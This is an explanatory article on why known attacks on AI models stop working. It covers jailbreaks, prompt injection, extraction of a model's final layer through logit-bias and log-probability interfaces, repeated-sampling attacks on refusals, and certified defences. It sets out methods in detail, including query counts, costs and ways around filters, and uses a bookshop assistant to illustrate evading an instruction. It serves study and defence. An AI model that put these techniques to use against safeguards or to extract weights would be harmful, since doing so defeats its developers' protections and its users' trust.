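# When Known Attacks on AI Models Stop Working, and How Durable the Fixes Are

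## What an attack technique is, and what it means for one to stop working

An attack technique is a reusable method for making an AI model do something that its developer or user did not intend. Each successful use is an instance of the technique. Adversarial machine learning, the field that studies these techniques, developed largely through work on image classifiers. Much of its research now concerns large language models, the systems behind chatbots and coding assistants.

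An attack technique that worked on one model often fails on its successor. Whether that failure means the weakness was fixed depends on why the technique failed, and some causes keep a technique from working for much longer than others.

### How a language model turns text into an answer

A language model works on tokens, short pieces of text that are often a word or part of a word. Each token has a number in a fixed vocabulary. *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (Carlini, Paleka and colleagues, 2024) gives a vocabulary size of 32,000 tokens for Meta's LLaMA models and about 100,000 for OpenAI's GPT-4. The model looks up a vector, or list of numbers, for each token in the prompt. Its layers then transform these vectors arithmetically until a single one represents the text so far. In the LLaMA models, this hidden vector holds between 4,096 and 8,192 numbers.

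The model multiplies the hidden vector g by a final weight matrix W to get z = W·g, which contains one score, called a logit, for each token in the vocabulary. The softmax function converts the logits into probabilities, giving token i a probability of e^(z_i) divided by the sum of e^(z_j) over all tokens j. The software draws one token from these probabilities, appends it to the text, and repeats the computation for the next token.

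A model generates refusals by the same random sampling. Training has made the opening words of a refusal very probable after a harmful request, but other openings keep a small probability. A setting called temperature controls how random the sampling is. A model can therefore refuse a request once and answer it when someone sends it again.

*Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, sorts attackers by what they control: some of the training data, the queries, the documents and web pages that the model reads while it works, or the weights themselves. Attackers also differ in what they can see. White-box access means seeing the weights and internals, which lets the attacker compute how any small change to the input would shift the output. Black-box access means seeing only the model's responses.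 *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) separates black-box interfaces that return output scores from those that return only text. Anyone who downloads an open-weight model, one whose weights the developer has released for others to run and retrain, has white-box access to it.

### The main families

Adversarial examples are inputs with a small alteration that makes a model produce the wrong output. In the best-known cases, an image classifier mistakes a stop sign for a speed limit sign. Adversarial examples work because a small but well-chosen change to the input can greatly change the output.

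A jailbreak is an input that gets a model to give help its safeguards are meant to withhold. Many jailbreaks work because safety training covers fewer kinds of input than the training that gave the model its abilities, so the model understands some requests it never learned to refuse. Others exploit the conflict between the model's training to follow instructions and its training to refuse. Most jailbreaks unlock one narrow behaviour. A universal jailbreak works on most harmful requests in a domain, though studies differ on what share counts as "most".

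An attacker can hide instructions in material that a model reads, such as a web page or an email, to make the model act against its user. Vassilev and colleagues call this indirect prompt injection and attribute it to a design in which the model receives data and instructions through the same channel, as one sequence of tokens.

Extraction attacks recover a model's parameters by querying it. Carlini and colleagues obtained the whole matrix W of two older OpenAI models for under $20. Their attack worked because the hidden vector is much shorter than the list of scores the model computes from it.

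### Four ways to stop working

An attack fails most cleanly when the property it exploited no longer exists. The attacker can't restore that property by changing the attack's wording or budget.

Alternatively, the weakness remains, but the system has learned to recognise and refuse the known input. Anthropic did something like this in June 2026, after Amazon researchers reported a way past the safeguards of its model Fable 5. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), a newly trained classifier blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases. It also produces more false positives, meaning that it flags harmless requests, during routine coding.

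Attackers can also lose the access an attack needs, even if the model doesn't change. OpenAI's interface once let users see probabilities for the tokens of their own prompt, which would have made extracting W cheaper, but the company has since removed that option.

Finally, an attack may still work but take more effort than the result is worth. Developers sometimes aim for this. Anthropic, for example, concedes that full robustness to jailbreaks is probably impossible, and counts the effort a successful jailbreak takes as one of the merits of its classifiers.

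An attack can stop working for several reasons, and these can look alike from outside. Suppose a bookshop runs an assistant that answers questions about fifty newly published detective novels. The assistant has the full texts in its files and an instruction not to reveal endings. A customer notices that it follows the instruction in ordinary prose but gives the ending away when asked for a table of chapters. The trick works on 40 of the 50 novels. A month later it works on only one, so the success rate has fallen from 80% to 2%. Any of four changes could have caused the drop.

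| What happened | What the shop changed | Why one novel still gives way | What a persistent customer can do |
|---|---|---|---|
| The property is gone | It took the last chapters out of the assistant's files | Its first chapter reveals the ending | Nothing, for the other 49 |
| The system recognises the input | It added a filter against requests for chapter tables | The filter misreads its odd title | Ask for a timeline instead |
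| The access is gone | It limited customers to a menu of ready-made questions | One menu question happens to produce a table | Borrow a staff account |
| The cost has risen | It retrained the assistant, which now slips about once in fifty requests | Luck | Keep asking, or buy the book |

Replaying the customer's old request gives 2% in every row. To tell the rows apart, someone has to reword the request, send it from another account, or send it a few hundred times. In practice, more than one row can apply at once. For example, retraining might remove the weakness for some novels and only make it rarer for others.

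### Fixed attacks and attack procedures

The customer's request is a fixed attack, a particular input that people reuse without change. An attack procedure is a search method that produces new inputs for whatever model it is run on. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) defines the difference formally. An attack instance is a transformation τ that takes a request P to an altered request P′. A jailbreaking method takes a model, a set of requests and a judge of success, and returns a set of such transformations. Because the model is one of the inputs, running the method on a new model may return transformations that nobody has seen before.

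How much a failure proves depends on whether the attack is a fixed input or a procedure for finding inputs. If a fixed input fails on a new model, the result applies only to that input, and all four explanations remain open. If a procedure fails after a long search with the access it needs, recognition of old inputs can't fully explain the failure, because the procedure could generate new ones. Even so, the search may have stopped too early. Some procedures take a lot of computation. One widely used gradient-based search makes 256,000 queries (500 steps of 512 each) to tune a 20-token suffix.

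The same distinction applies to tests of defences. A static test replays a fixed set of known attacks, while an adaptive attack is designed or tuned against the specific defence being tested. Adaptive attacks can succeed far more often. Nasr and colleagues used them to break 12 published defences, most with success rates above 90%, although most of those defences had originally reported rates near zero.

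### Where a fix can sit

Developers can intervene in five places. Training changes the model's weights, for example by training it on attacks paired with the responses it should have given. Changing the architecture alters the computation, such as the shape of the layer that produces the scores. The interface determines what outsiders can send and see, and a provider can hide the scores, fix the temperature or cap the number of queries. A safeguard classifier is a separate model or probe that inspects requests, responses or internal activations and can block an exchange. The surrounding software limits what a bad output can do. Vassilev and colleagues describe applications whose designers assume that prompt injection will sometimes succeed and therefore divide the work among several models with different permissions.

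Some of these places usually go with one way of stopping an attack. Classifiers recognise attacks, interface changes withdraw the access that attacks need, and changes to the architecture or surrounding software are the most likely to remove an exploited property entirely. Training is harder to categorise because it may close the gap that an attack exploited, or it may teach the model to recognise only the examples in the training set. These two results look the same until someone tries inputs from outside that set.

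Nearly every fix also has a downside for legitimate users. Interface options that leak information usually exist because customers had a use for them. Classifiers miss some harmful requests and block some harmless ones, and Anthropic deliberately sets its own to block some requests that are probably harmless, as a margin of safety.

### What an attack success rate measures

Most of the evidence on attacks is reported as an attack success rate. Chouldechova and colleagues point out that this is usually the share of goals achieved, where a goal is one harmful request from a test set, rather than the share of attempts that succeed. A goal often counts as achieved if any one of many attempts succeeds, so the rate can depend heavily on the number of attempts.

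Suppose an attack succeeds on 2% of tries and the tries are independent. The chance that 100 tries all fail is 0.98^100, or about 13%, so the chance of at least one success is about 87%. With ten tries, it is about 18%. In general, the chance of at least one success in K tries is 1 − (1 − p)^K, where p is the chance of success on each try.

Published comparisons have made the mistake of giving one attack more chances to succeed than another. Chouldechova and colleagues examine a comparison by Huang and colleagues, which reported success rates of 89% for a new method and 31% for an established one. The new method had 392 responses per request in which to succeed, while the established method had one.

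An attack's measured success rate also depends on how success is judged. Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, ran eight attacks on three small open-weight models. When they counted every response without a stock refusal phrase as a success, translating requests into less common languages had a 96.0% success rate. When a second model judged whether the answer was specific and convincing, the same attack's rate was 2.7%. They read the responses from one of the three models and found that 31 of 50 only translated the request back into English.

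Nguyen and colleagues also tested repetition by sending 50 harmful requests, unaltered, 100 times each to Llama 2, an older Meta model, at a default temperature. The judging model had found no successes when each request was tried once. Over 100 tries, it found at least one success for half of the requests, while an informal check by hand put the share at about 42%. A single refusal is therefore weak evidence that a model will keep refusing the same request.

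### Why real tries are not independent

The formula assumes that every try has the same chance of success, and measured results differ from what it predicts. The table compares its predictions with figures for four versions of Anthropic's Claude Opus under prompt injection. The figures come from The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*, from VentureBeat, and from Schneier on Security's *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026). The tests differ, so the table can't be used to rank the models.

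| Model | One try | Number of tries | Measured success by then | Formula |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.5 | 4.7% | 10 | 33.6% | 38% |
| Opus 4.5 | 4.7% | 100 | 63% | 99% |
| Opus 4.6, operating a graphical interface, no safeguards | 17.8% | 200 | 78.6% | over 99.9% |
| Opus 4.8 | 0.5% | 15 | 5.5% | 7% |
| Opus 5 | 0.2% | 15 | 2.0% | 3% |

Every measured figure is lower than the formula's, and the gap is largest with many tries. Differences between targets would produce this pattern. In the bookshop with the missing last chapters, the average success rate is 2%, but every try works on one novel and no try works on the other 49, so a hundred tries on each still yield one ending. For any given average success rate, repeated tries succeed on a smaller share of targets when the rate varies between targets.

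*Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling* (2026) models this by giving each request its own success probability, drawn from a Beta distribution, which covers values between 0 and 1 and has two parameters, α and β, and mean α/(α + β). The share of requests still unbroken after N tries then shrinks roughly in proportion to N^(−α), far more slowly than the exponential decline of (1 − p)^N. With α = 0.1 and β = 4.9, values chosen here only for illustration, the average chance per try is again 2%, but 100 tries break about 27% of requests, compared with 87% if every request had the same 2% chance.

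Other departures from the formula depend on the attacker and the system. An attacker who studies each refusal and adjusts the next attempt can raise the chance of success over successive tries, which the formula does not allow for. If the software always picks the most probable token, an unchanged request gets the same answer every time, so repeating it doesn't help. Providers can also monitor use, ban accounts and cap queries, so the hundredth try on a hosted service may never take place. An attacker who runs an open-weight model on their own hardware faces no such controls, and only the available computing power limits the number of tries.

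## Recovering a model's output layer, an attack with an exactly known stopping condition

The extraction attack that Carlini and colleagues ran on OpenAI's models rests on a short theorem in linear algebra. The theorem's assumptions are explicit, so a developer can work out beforehand which changes to the model or its interface will stop the attack. Jailbreaks and prompt injections are less predictable, because the next attempt may succeed even after many have failed.

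The attack recovers only the final layer, and Carlini and colleagues see no obvious way to reach the earlier layers, because they are nonlinear. But the attack does reveal the final layer's width, which is often a clue to the model's total size, and many companies keep that size secret. According to the paper, nobody had previously extracted any precise information about a deployed transformer, the type of network behind most current language models.

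### Why the scores reveal the layer

In the formula z = W·g, the matrix W has l rows and h columns, where l is the number of tokens in the vocabulary and h is the length of the hidden vector g. Every score vector z is a weighted sum of the h columns of W, so all the score vectors lie in one h-dimensional subspace of an l-dimensional space, however many prompts someone tries. Researchers call this restriction the softmax bottleneck.

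Take a toy model with h = 2 and l = 5. Let the rows of W be (1, 0), (0, 1), (1, 1), (2, −1) and (−1, 3). A hidden vector (a, b) then gives the scores a, b, a + b, 2a − b and −a + 3b.

| Prompt | Hidden vector (secret) | Scores |
|---|---|---|
| A | (1, 2) | (1, 2, 3, 0, 5) |
| B | (3, 1) | (3, 1, 4, 5, 0) |
| C | (−1, 3) | (−1, 3, 2, −5, 10) |

The score vectors of A and B aren't multiples of each other, so they span a plane. The scores for C equal twice those for A minus those for B, so they lie in the same plane, as do the scores for any other prompt. Someone who sees only the last column can count the independent vectors, find that there are never more than two, and conclude that h = 2.

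In general, if the columns of a matrix Q are n score vectors, then Q = W·H, where the columns of H are the matching hidden vectors. The rank of a matrix is its number of linearly independent columns, and a product can't have a higher rank than either of its factors. So Q has rank at most h, and exactly h when W and H both have rank h.

An attacker can also use the same vectors to recover W up to a linear transformation. In the toy model, the scores for A and B form a 5 × 2 matrix equal to W·G, where G contains the two secret hidden vectors. The attacker can't separate W from G, because for any invertible matrix S, replacing W with W·S and every hidden vector g with S⁻¹·g leaves all the scores unchanged. Carlini and colleagues prove that real transformers have this kind of ambiguity, so no attacker can recover W exactly from the scores alone.

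Interfaces that return numerical scores usually give log-probabilities, the logarithms of the softmax probabilities, instead of raw scores. Adding the same constant to every raw score doesn't change these probabilities, so an outsider learns only the differences between scores. Those differences are enough for the attack, because the outsider can subtract each vector's average from its entries and count as before.

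### Conditions that stop the attack

The attack fails if the attacker has h responses or fewer. The rank of Q can't exceed n, so the attacker learns only that each new vector has been independent of the earlier ones. In the toy model, two responses span a plane, but the attacker needs a third to see that the vectors stay in it. Each response must also cover more than h tokens. When Carlini and colleagues attacked Pythia-1.4B, an open model with h = 2,048, they could determine h only after slightly more than 2,048 responses.

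The hidden vectors must also fill all h dimensions, which those of GPT-2 Small barely do. The model has 768 hidden dimensions, but at its default numerical precision the attack found 757, because the hidden vectors varied in only that many directions.

The attacker can't fill in Q without usable information about the scores. Hiding the scores isn't enough to prevent this, because the model's choice of token also depends on them. OpenAI and Google offered a feature called logit bias that let customers raise or lower the scores of specific tokens before the softmax. Each token the model then picks reveals a comparison between adjusted scores, and enough comparisons determine the differences between the original scores.

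Carlini and colleagues calculate the minimum number of queries this kind of attack needs. If a customer can adjust N tokens at once, one response carries at most about log₂ N bits of information. Specifying a score to within ε on a range of width B takes log₂(B/ε) bits, so the attacker needs at least log₂(B/ε)/log₂ N queries per score. OpenAI allowed 300 adjusted tokens. With B = 100 and 18 bits of precision (ε = 2⁻¹⁸), the minimum is about 3.0 queries per score, assuming that scores are spread evenly over the range. The best attack of this kind used 3.7. When the interface also showed log-probabilities, an attack needed only a quarter of a query per score.

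Noise makes it harder to count the independent vectors. If the interface adds a small random error to each score, the third score in the toy model no longer equals the sum of the first two, and five noisy vectors will almost always be independent. Attackers therefore use singular values, which measure how far a set of vectors extends in each of several perpendicular directions. Without noise, h of these values are large and the rest are close to zero. The attack fails once the noise is as large as the smallest of those h values, because the drop after the h-th value disappears. Ordinary rounding adds far too little noise to cause this. Carlini and colleagues ran LLaMA 7B at 16, 8 and 4 bits of precision and recovered the same h from the same number of queries each time.

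Finally, the attack fails if h is at least as large as l. With h = 5, the toy model could produce score vectors in every direction of its five-dimensional space. The count would stop at five, the number of tokens, which is already known. The subspace would be the whole space whatever numbers W contained, so finding it would reveal nothing about those numbers.

Some of these conditions are likely to last longer than others. An attacker can buy more responses, and a provider can reopen an interface at a customer's request. Only the last condition removes the property the attack depends on.

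### What the attacks recovered

On six open models, where the true values were known, Carlini and colleagues found h to within one dimension in every case except GPT-2 Small. The largest was LLaMA 65B, with h = 8,192. After they aligned the recovered matrix with the real one using the best linear transformation, the typical error per weight was between 0.00003 and 0.0006, compared with about 0.02 for random weights.

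The researchers then attacked five OpenAI models with the company's permission. OpenAI confirmed the sizes they recovered for all five and asked them not to publish those of the two GPT-3.5 models.

| OpenAI model | h | Cost of finding h | Cost of recovering W |
|---|---|---|---|
| ada | 1,024 | $1 | $4 |
| babbage | 2,048 | $2 | $12 |
| babbage-002 | 1,536 | $2 | $12 (estimate) |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct | withheld | $200 | $2,000 (estimate) |
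| gpt-3.5-turbo-1106 | withheld | $800 | $8,000 (estimate) |

Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta (2024), in *Logits of API-Protected LLMs Leak Proprietary Information*, independently found the same weakness. They collected nearly 6,000 score vectors from a version of gpt-3.5-turbo and saw the singular values drop between positions 4,600 and 4,650. They guessed that the true size was 4,096, because designers usually choose powers of two, and that some 500 corrupted responses had inflated the count. The guess may well be right, but it relies on that design convention as well as on the algebra. The result also shows that imperfect data can inflate the count without hiding the drop.

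Carlini and colleagues treat the leak as a vulnerability and propose ways to close it, but Finlayson and colleagues would rather keep it open, because the subspace identifies a model. If the subspace changes, the provider has changed the final layer. If the scores change but the subspace doesn't, the provider may have altered a hidden prompt or retrained only part of the model. Customers could use this to catch unannounced updates or a company reselling an open model under another name.

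Most models rescale the hidden vector to a fixed length just before the final layer, which lets an attacker go further and recover W up to a rotation or reflection. The rescaling places the hidden vectors on a sphere, and W stretches that sphere into an ellipse, or its higher-dimensional equivalent. Finding the ellipse narrows S considerably. In the toy model, five points determine the ellipse. In general it takes h(h + 3)/2 points, or about 8.4 million for h = 4,096.

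*Every Language Model Has a Forgery-Resistant Signature* (Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta, 2025) puts the cost of this at about $1,000 for babbage-002, $150,000 for gpt-3.5-turbo, and more than $16 million for a 70-billion-parameter model at GPT-4 Turbo's prices. Fitting the ellipse also takes time proportional to h⁶. A rough extrapolation from small cases suggests that this would take thousands of years on 64 processors for a typical 70-billion-parameter model. The algebra allows this stronger attack, but the money and computing time required make it impractical, at least until someone finds a faster method.

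### The proposed remedies and their costs

The simplest remedy is to stop offering logit bias. In 2024, Finlayson and colleagues knew of no way to recover full outputs without it. Removing it would hurt customers who use it to keep a model to a required format, suppress unwanted words or imitate the effects of retraining.

As a compromise, Carlini and colleagues also suggested letting customers ban tokens but not adjust their scores. They expected this to prevent the attack while preserving some of the uses. Finlayson, Grivas and colleagues (2026) weakened that expectation in *Token Rankings are Unforgeable Language Model Signatures*. They point out that an interface for banning tokens indirectly reveals the order in which the model ranks them, and they show that complete rankings, even without probabilities, are enough to reconstruct the final layer approximately.

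Their method works because tokens whose scores rise and fall together across prompts also tend to rise and fall together in the rankings. With enough rankings, these correlations reveal the subspace. The proof assumes that hidden vectors follow a bell-shaped distribution and that every token's score varies by about the same amount. The researchers found that the first assumption was only roughly true for a real model, while the second held well. The attack still worked fairly well on Pythia-70M, a very small model, though less precisely than the attacks that use scores.

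A provider can limit this leak by revealing only the top tokens in each ranking. For Pythia-70M, the reconstruction was worse than using the final layer of a similar model until the interface revealed roughly 16,000 of about 50,000 tokens. A ban-list interface would need an equivalent cap on the number of bans.

Providers could also let customers use logit bias or see log-probabilities, but not both in the same query. Carlini and colleagues estimate that having both makes the attack ten times cheaper. This restriction inconveniences customers little, but it makes the attack more expensive without stopping it.

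The attacker must learn at least h scores per prompt, so a provider could try to stop the attack by limiting the number of queries. If each query reveals five scores, the provider could hide any h above some threshold by capping the biased queries for any one prompt at a fifth of that threshold. But a threshold based on the model's true h would reveal h. An attacker could also spread the queries over many accounts, so the provider would have to record every customer's queries and pool them, and pooling creates privacy risks. A less strict option is to monitor for suspicious patterns of queries, but attackers have often defeated earlier detectors of this type.

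A provider could also add noise to the scores. Carlini and colleagues considered noise that stays the same when someone repeats a prompt, since an attacker could average out noise that changed each time. Enough noise would prevent the attack but make the scores less useful to everyone else. The researchers describe their experiments on this trade-off as preliminary.

A provider can disguise h by changing the final layer after training. It adds columns to W, perpendicular to the existing ones, and extends each hidden vector with random numbers. The new columns are small enough to leave the model's predictions nearly unchanged and large enough to look genuine. With this change, GPT-2 Small appeared to have 1,024 dimensions instead of 768. The change requires no retraining, but the real columns of W still lie within the larger subspace that the attacker recovers. Carlini and colleagues report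 that the disguise works against their standard method, and they report no adaptive attack on it.

Removing the bottleneck requires changing the architecture. Carlini and colleagues propose expanding the hidden vector to more than l numbers, applying a nonlinear function, and only then computing the scores. The nonlinear function bends the h-dimensional subspace into a curved surface that can extend in all l directions, so counting independent vectors no longer gives h. Without the nonlinear function, adding a wider layer wouldn't help, because the product of two matrices can't have a higher rank than either of them.

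The obstacle is the size of the proposed final layer. With h = 4,096 and l = 100,000, the ordinary final layer has about 410 million weights, while the proposed one would have more than 10 billion in its last matrix alone.

Finlayson and colleagues suggest reducing l instead, as in models that work on raw bytes rather than tokens. A byte has only 256 possible values, so h easily exceeds l and the scores can fill the whole output space. This is the most expensive remedy on their list because the provider would have to train a new model, but it is also the one they say would fully prevent their attack.

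Even then, a model's scores may keep other regularities. In *Sequences of Logits Reveal the Low Rank Structure of Language Models*, Golowich, Liu and Shetty (2025) built matrices from the scores for many combinations of prompts and partial responses, and found them close to low rank across a wide range of models. The shape of the final layer doesn't by itself explain this, since it restricts only the scores for one next token at a time. The researchers could also generate a response to one prompt by combining the model's outputs on unrelated or nonsensical prompts.

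*Provably Learning from Modern Language Models via Low Logit Rank* (2025) defines a model as having logit rank d if every matrix of this kind has rank at most d. Such a model is equivalent to a simple system with a d-dimensional hidden state. Real models satisfy the definition only approximately, so the result doesn't provide an exact stopping point like the one for the attack on W.

### Whether the interface restrictions have held

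The restrictions providers chose have protected the weight matrix W better than the hidden dimension h. After Carlini and colleagues disclosed the attack, OpenAI stopped logit bias from affecting the log-probabilities it returned. This blocked the cheapest versions of the attack, but not those that rely only on the model's choice of token. Google also changed its interface, though the researchers don't say how.

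Finlayson and colleagues concluded that OpenAI was relying on the remaining attacks being inefficient. For a model like gpt-3.5-turbo, they estimated that finding the subspace would cost about $16,000 without log-probabilities, compared with $400 to $500 with them. The subspace has to be found only once, unless the provider changes W. After that, about h scores determine all l of them, so each later output costs far less to reconstruct, and the first attacker can publish the subspace for others to use.

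Providers seem to have restricted their interfaces in stages after that. *Better Language Model Inversion by Compactly Representing Next-Token Distributions* (2025), a study of recovering hidden prompts from output scores, describes OpenAI's interface in mid-2025 as still offering logit bias and the log-probability of the most likely token, which together were enough to work out the log-probability of any token. By that autumn, according to Finlayson and colleagues, OpenAI was the only major commercial provider still offering log-probabilities, and only for a handful of models. In July 2026, *Black-Box Inference of LLM Architectural Properties with Restrictive API Access* (Ellis, Wang and colleagues) reported that most commercial providers reveal at most the log-probability of the token the model produces and no longer offer logit bias. The 2024 attacks don't work on such an interface.

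Ellis and colleagues then showed that one log-probability per token still reveals something about h. Their method, NightVision, samples a model's responses to many prompts until the same set of tokens has appeared for every prompt. It then builds a matrix from the log-probabilities and looks for the drop in its singular values. As before, the attack needs at least h prompts and more than h shared tokens, but these conditions are much harder to meet because the attacker has to wait for each token to turn up by chance.

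On 32 open models, the estimates of h were off by 23% on average. They were exact for four models and within 10% for twelve. For models with billions of parameters, the method needed more than 200 billion tokens, which would cost over $200,000 at an illustrative price of $1 per million tokens. By comparison, the 2024 attack found the size of a GPT-3.5 model for $200 to $800. NightVision also uses response times to estimate a model's depth and total parameter count, with average errors of up to 53% for models above three billion parameters. A provider can't easily hide response times, and restricting access to scores doesn't affect them.

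Where providers still offer logit bias, even an interface that returns only the chosen token reveals more than the 2024 theory allowed. In exact arithmetic, no such interface can distinguish two score vectors that differ only by a constant added to every score. But computers store numbers with limited precision, and the gaps between representable numbers double at each power of two. *Logit Leakage through Floating-Point Bias Addition* (Chen and Gong, 2026) shows that adding a bias that carries a score past a power of two changes how the computer rounds it, which can change which token is chosen. Chen and Gong used these changes to recover the missing constant, and with it the original scores.

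They demonstrated the leak in three widely used programs for running language models, and extracted the complete final layer of a small model with 512 tokens and h = 64, again up to a linear transformation. The leak requires stable, repeatable scores and a model that always picks the highest-scoring token. Their fix keeps logit bias available but has the software subtract the largest score from all scores before adding the bias. In controlled tests, this removed every difference they had observed between score vectors that differed only by a constant, and the model chose the same tokens under the random biases they tried. The fix doesn't hide the relative scores, so an attacker with access to logit bias can still find the subspace.

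## What can be proved about blocking attacks in general

The rank argument shows exactly when one attack, the extraction of W, must fail. Researchers have also proved theorems about whole classes of attacks and defences. Some, often called certificates, guarantee that every attack of a stated kind will fail on a given input. Others, called impossibility results, show that no defence of a stated kind can be perfect. Each theorem applies only to the attacks or defences it defines, so attackers can look for attacks that a certificate doesn't cover, and developers can look for defences that an impossibility result doesn't rule out.

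### Randomized smoothing

For years, researchers tested new defences for image classifiers against known attacks, and others then broke many of those defences with stronger attacks. *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter, 2019) proved a guarantee that holds no matter how an attacker searches for inputs that fool the classifier.

Randomized smoothing works with any existing classifier. It makes many copies of an image and adds random noise to every pixel of each copy, drawn from a bell curve with standard deviation σ. The original classifier labels each noisy copy, and the smoothed classifier returns the most common label.

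Let pA be the probability that a noisy copy gets the most common label, and pB the probability that it gets the runner-up. Cohen and colleagues prove that no change to the image smaller than R can alter the smoothed classifier's answer, where

R = (σ/2)(Φ⁻¹(pA) − Φ⁻¹(pB)).

The function Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a position on the standard bell curve, so Φ⁻¹(0.5) = 0, Φ⁻¹(0.99) ≈ 2.33 and Φ⁻¹(0.01) ≈ −2.33. Suppose σ = 0.5, and the classifier labels 99% of the noisy copies of a photograph "stop sign" and 1% "speed limit". Then R = 0.25 × 4.65, or about 1.16.

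The size of a change is the square root of the sum of the squared changes to each pixel value, where pixel values run from 0 to 1. A change of size 1 could take a single pixel across its full range, or shift a thousand pixels by 8 steps each on the usual scale of 0 to 255.

An attacker who changes the image by a distance d also shifts the cloud of noisy copies by d. The old and new clouds overlap, which limits how many votes the shift can remove. The proof uses the classifier that loses the most votes among all those with the same pA. This classifier has a flat boundary at right angles to the shift. After the shift, its share of "stop sign" votes is Φ(Φ⁻¹(pA) − d/σ), where Φ converts a position back into a probability. Every other classifier keeps at least this share. In the example, a shift of 0.5 leaves at least about 91% of the votes, and a shift of 1.16 leaves at least 50%.

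The formula is also the best possible if only pA and pB are known about the classifier. For any change larger than R, Cohen and colleagues construct a classifier with the same pA and pB whose smoothed answer changes.

Nobody can compute pA exactly for a neural network, so the software estimates it by sampling. If 688 noisy copies in a row get the same label, pA is at least 99%, with 99.9% confidence. Certifying a larger radius takes far more copies. Cohen and colleagues used 100,000 per image, and certifying one ImageNet photograph took 110 seconds.

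A certificate guarantees that the label won't change, not that it is correct. An attacker may also be able to use a change smaller than R to make the vote so close that the software declines to answer.

### The cost in accuracy and the best recent results

Noise that hides an attacker's changes also hides details the classifier needs. On ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 categories, raising the noise level σ from 0.25 to 1.00 cut the smoothed classifier's accuracy on unaltered images from 67% to 44%.

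*LipNeXt* (Hu, Hu and Fredrikson, 2026) avoids noise by limiting how fast the network's scores can change. If moving the input by a distance d can change a score by at most K·d, the network has a Lipschitz constant of at most K. For a two-way classifier that decides by the sign of a score f(x), moving the input by less than |f(x)|/K then cannot change the label. This certificate has no sampling error, but keeping K small requires building the network from layers that never increase distances, which restricts what it can learn.

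The table gives results on ImageNet. Certified accuracy is the share of test images that the classifier labels correctly and for which it has a certificate at the given radius.

| Method | Radius | Certified accuracy | Accuracy on unaltered images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smoothing, Cohen and colleagues | 0.5 | 49% | 67% |
| Smoothing, Cohen and colleagues | 1.0 | 37% | 57% |
| Smoothing, Cohen and colleagues | 3.0 | 12% | 44% |
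| Lipschitz bound, Hu and colleagues | 0.14 | 41.2% | 57.0% |
| Lipschitz bound, Hu and colleagues | 1.0 | 22.4% | 41.0% |

The 2026 result at radius 1 is lower than the 2019 smoothing result, but its guarantee is stricter. The best earlier Lipschitz model in the comparison reached only 14.2%. Hu and colleagues achieved the 2026 result with a network of two billion parameters, and accuracy was still rising with network size. On CIFAR-10, an easier dataset with ten categories, their largest model reached 81.7% certified accuracy at radius 0.14 and 55.8% at radius 0.42.

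Smoothing has improved too. Some versions use a second model to remove the noise from each copy before classification. *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift* (2025) describes a way to train the classifier to cope with the denoiser's mistakes. This raised certified accuracy by 2.7 and 3.8 percentage points at radii of 0.75 and 1.00, reportedly the best results at those radii. But denoising can lower accuracy when nobody is attacking. In *Beyond Classification* (2025), a high-noise setting cut accuracy on one classification task from 94.9% to 80.6%, while a low-noise setting did not reduce it.

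Other work aims to make certificates require less computation. *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (Lin, Mazumder and colleagues, 2026) replaces most of the sampling with a calculation and reports speedups of up to 494 times on small devices. The calculation treats part of the network as if it responded linearly to noise. Lin and colleagues argue that the certificates remain valid, but each one depends on that approximation as well as on the original theorem.

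### Why "small" is hard to define for text

Numerical distance is a rough guide to what people notice in images, but a poor guide to meaning in text. Deleting "not" from "do not reveal the ending" removes three letters and a space, and reverses the instruction. The bookshop customer who asks for a timeline instead of a table of chapters changes most of the words but still wants the same secret. A radius measured in characters would cover the deletion but miss the reworded request.

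*Randomized Smoothing Meets Vision-Language Models* (2025) points out that smoothing is a method for classifiers. Chatbots produce open-ended text, so researchers who apply smoothing to jailbreaks first reduce each response to a label such as "harmful" or "harmless".

SmoothLLM, one such defence, makes several copies of a prompt, changes random characters in each, and follows the majority of the results. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) gives a certificate for it based on the number of characters in which two strings differ. The certificate assumes that the attacker has added a suffix to the prompt and the suffix stops working once at least k of its characters change.

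Suppose a prompt has 20 characters, 10 of them in the attacker's suffix. The defence changes 4 characters at random in each copy of the prompt, and the attack fails if at least k = 2 of those are in the suffix. This happens in about 71% of copies. With ten copies, the chance that the attack fails in at least half is about 96%. But the calculation assumes that k = 2. If an attack written in ordinary prose survives a few spelling mistakes, the certificate gives no protection against it.

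*Towards Realistic Guarantees* (2025) loosens the assumption by allowing for a small probability that the attack still works after k changes, and by using measured success rates to estimate the effect of fewer changes. It still assumes that the attacker can't see the random changes or adjust the suffix while the defence is running. *Provable Defense Framework for LLM Jailbreaks via Noise-Augumented Alignment* (2026) instead counts changes to the tokens that carry a prompt's meaning. It deletes most of those tokens at random from each copy, so many copies contain none of the attacker's. If an attacker controls 5 of 100 such tokens and each copy keeps 10, about 58% of copies contain none of the 5. Keeping fewer tokens raises that share but gives the classifier less text to judge. The certificate still covers only a limited number of changed tokens, and someone who writes the whole prompt can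 change all of them.

### The inseparability theorem

Pant, Lohani and Kumar (2026) argue in *On the Inseparability of Instructions and Data in Shared-Embedding Sequence Models* that no defence inside an ordinary language model can be guaranteed to prevent every prompt injection.

In their setting, an application joins a developer's trusted instructions, s, to untrusted text, u, from a user or a web page. They focus on what they call control decisions: whether to refuse, whether to use a tool, which policy to apply and whether to write to memory.

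Pant and colleagues define perfect prevention through a property called Semantic-Faithful Control. For any instructions s and any two untrusted texts u and u′ that mean the same thing, the model must assign the same probabilities to its control decisions whether it receives u or u′. It may refuse a request because of what the request asks for, but the request's encoding must make no difference. Two texts count as having the same meaning if they differ only in encoding, such as disguised characters, or in added strings that mean nothing.

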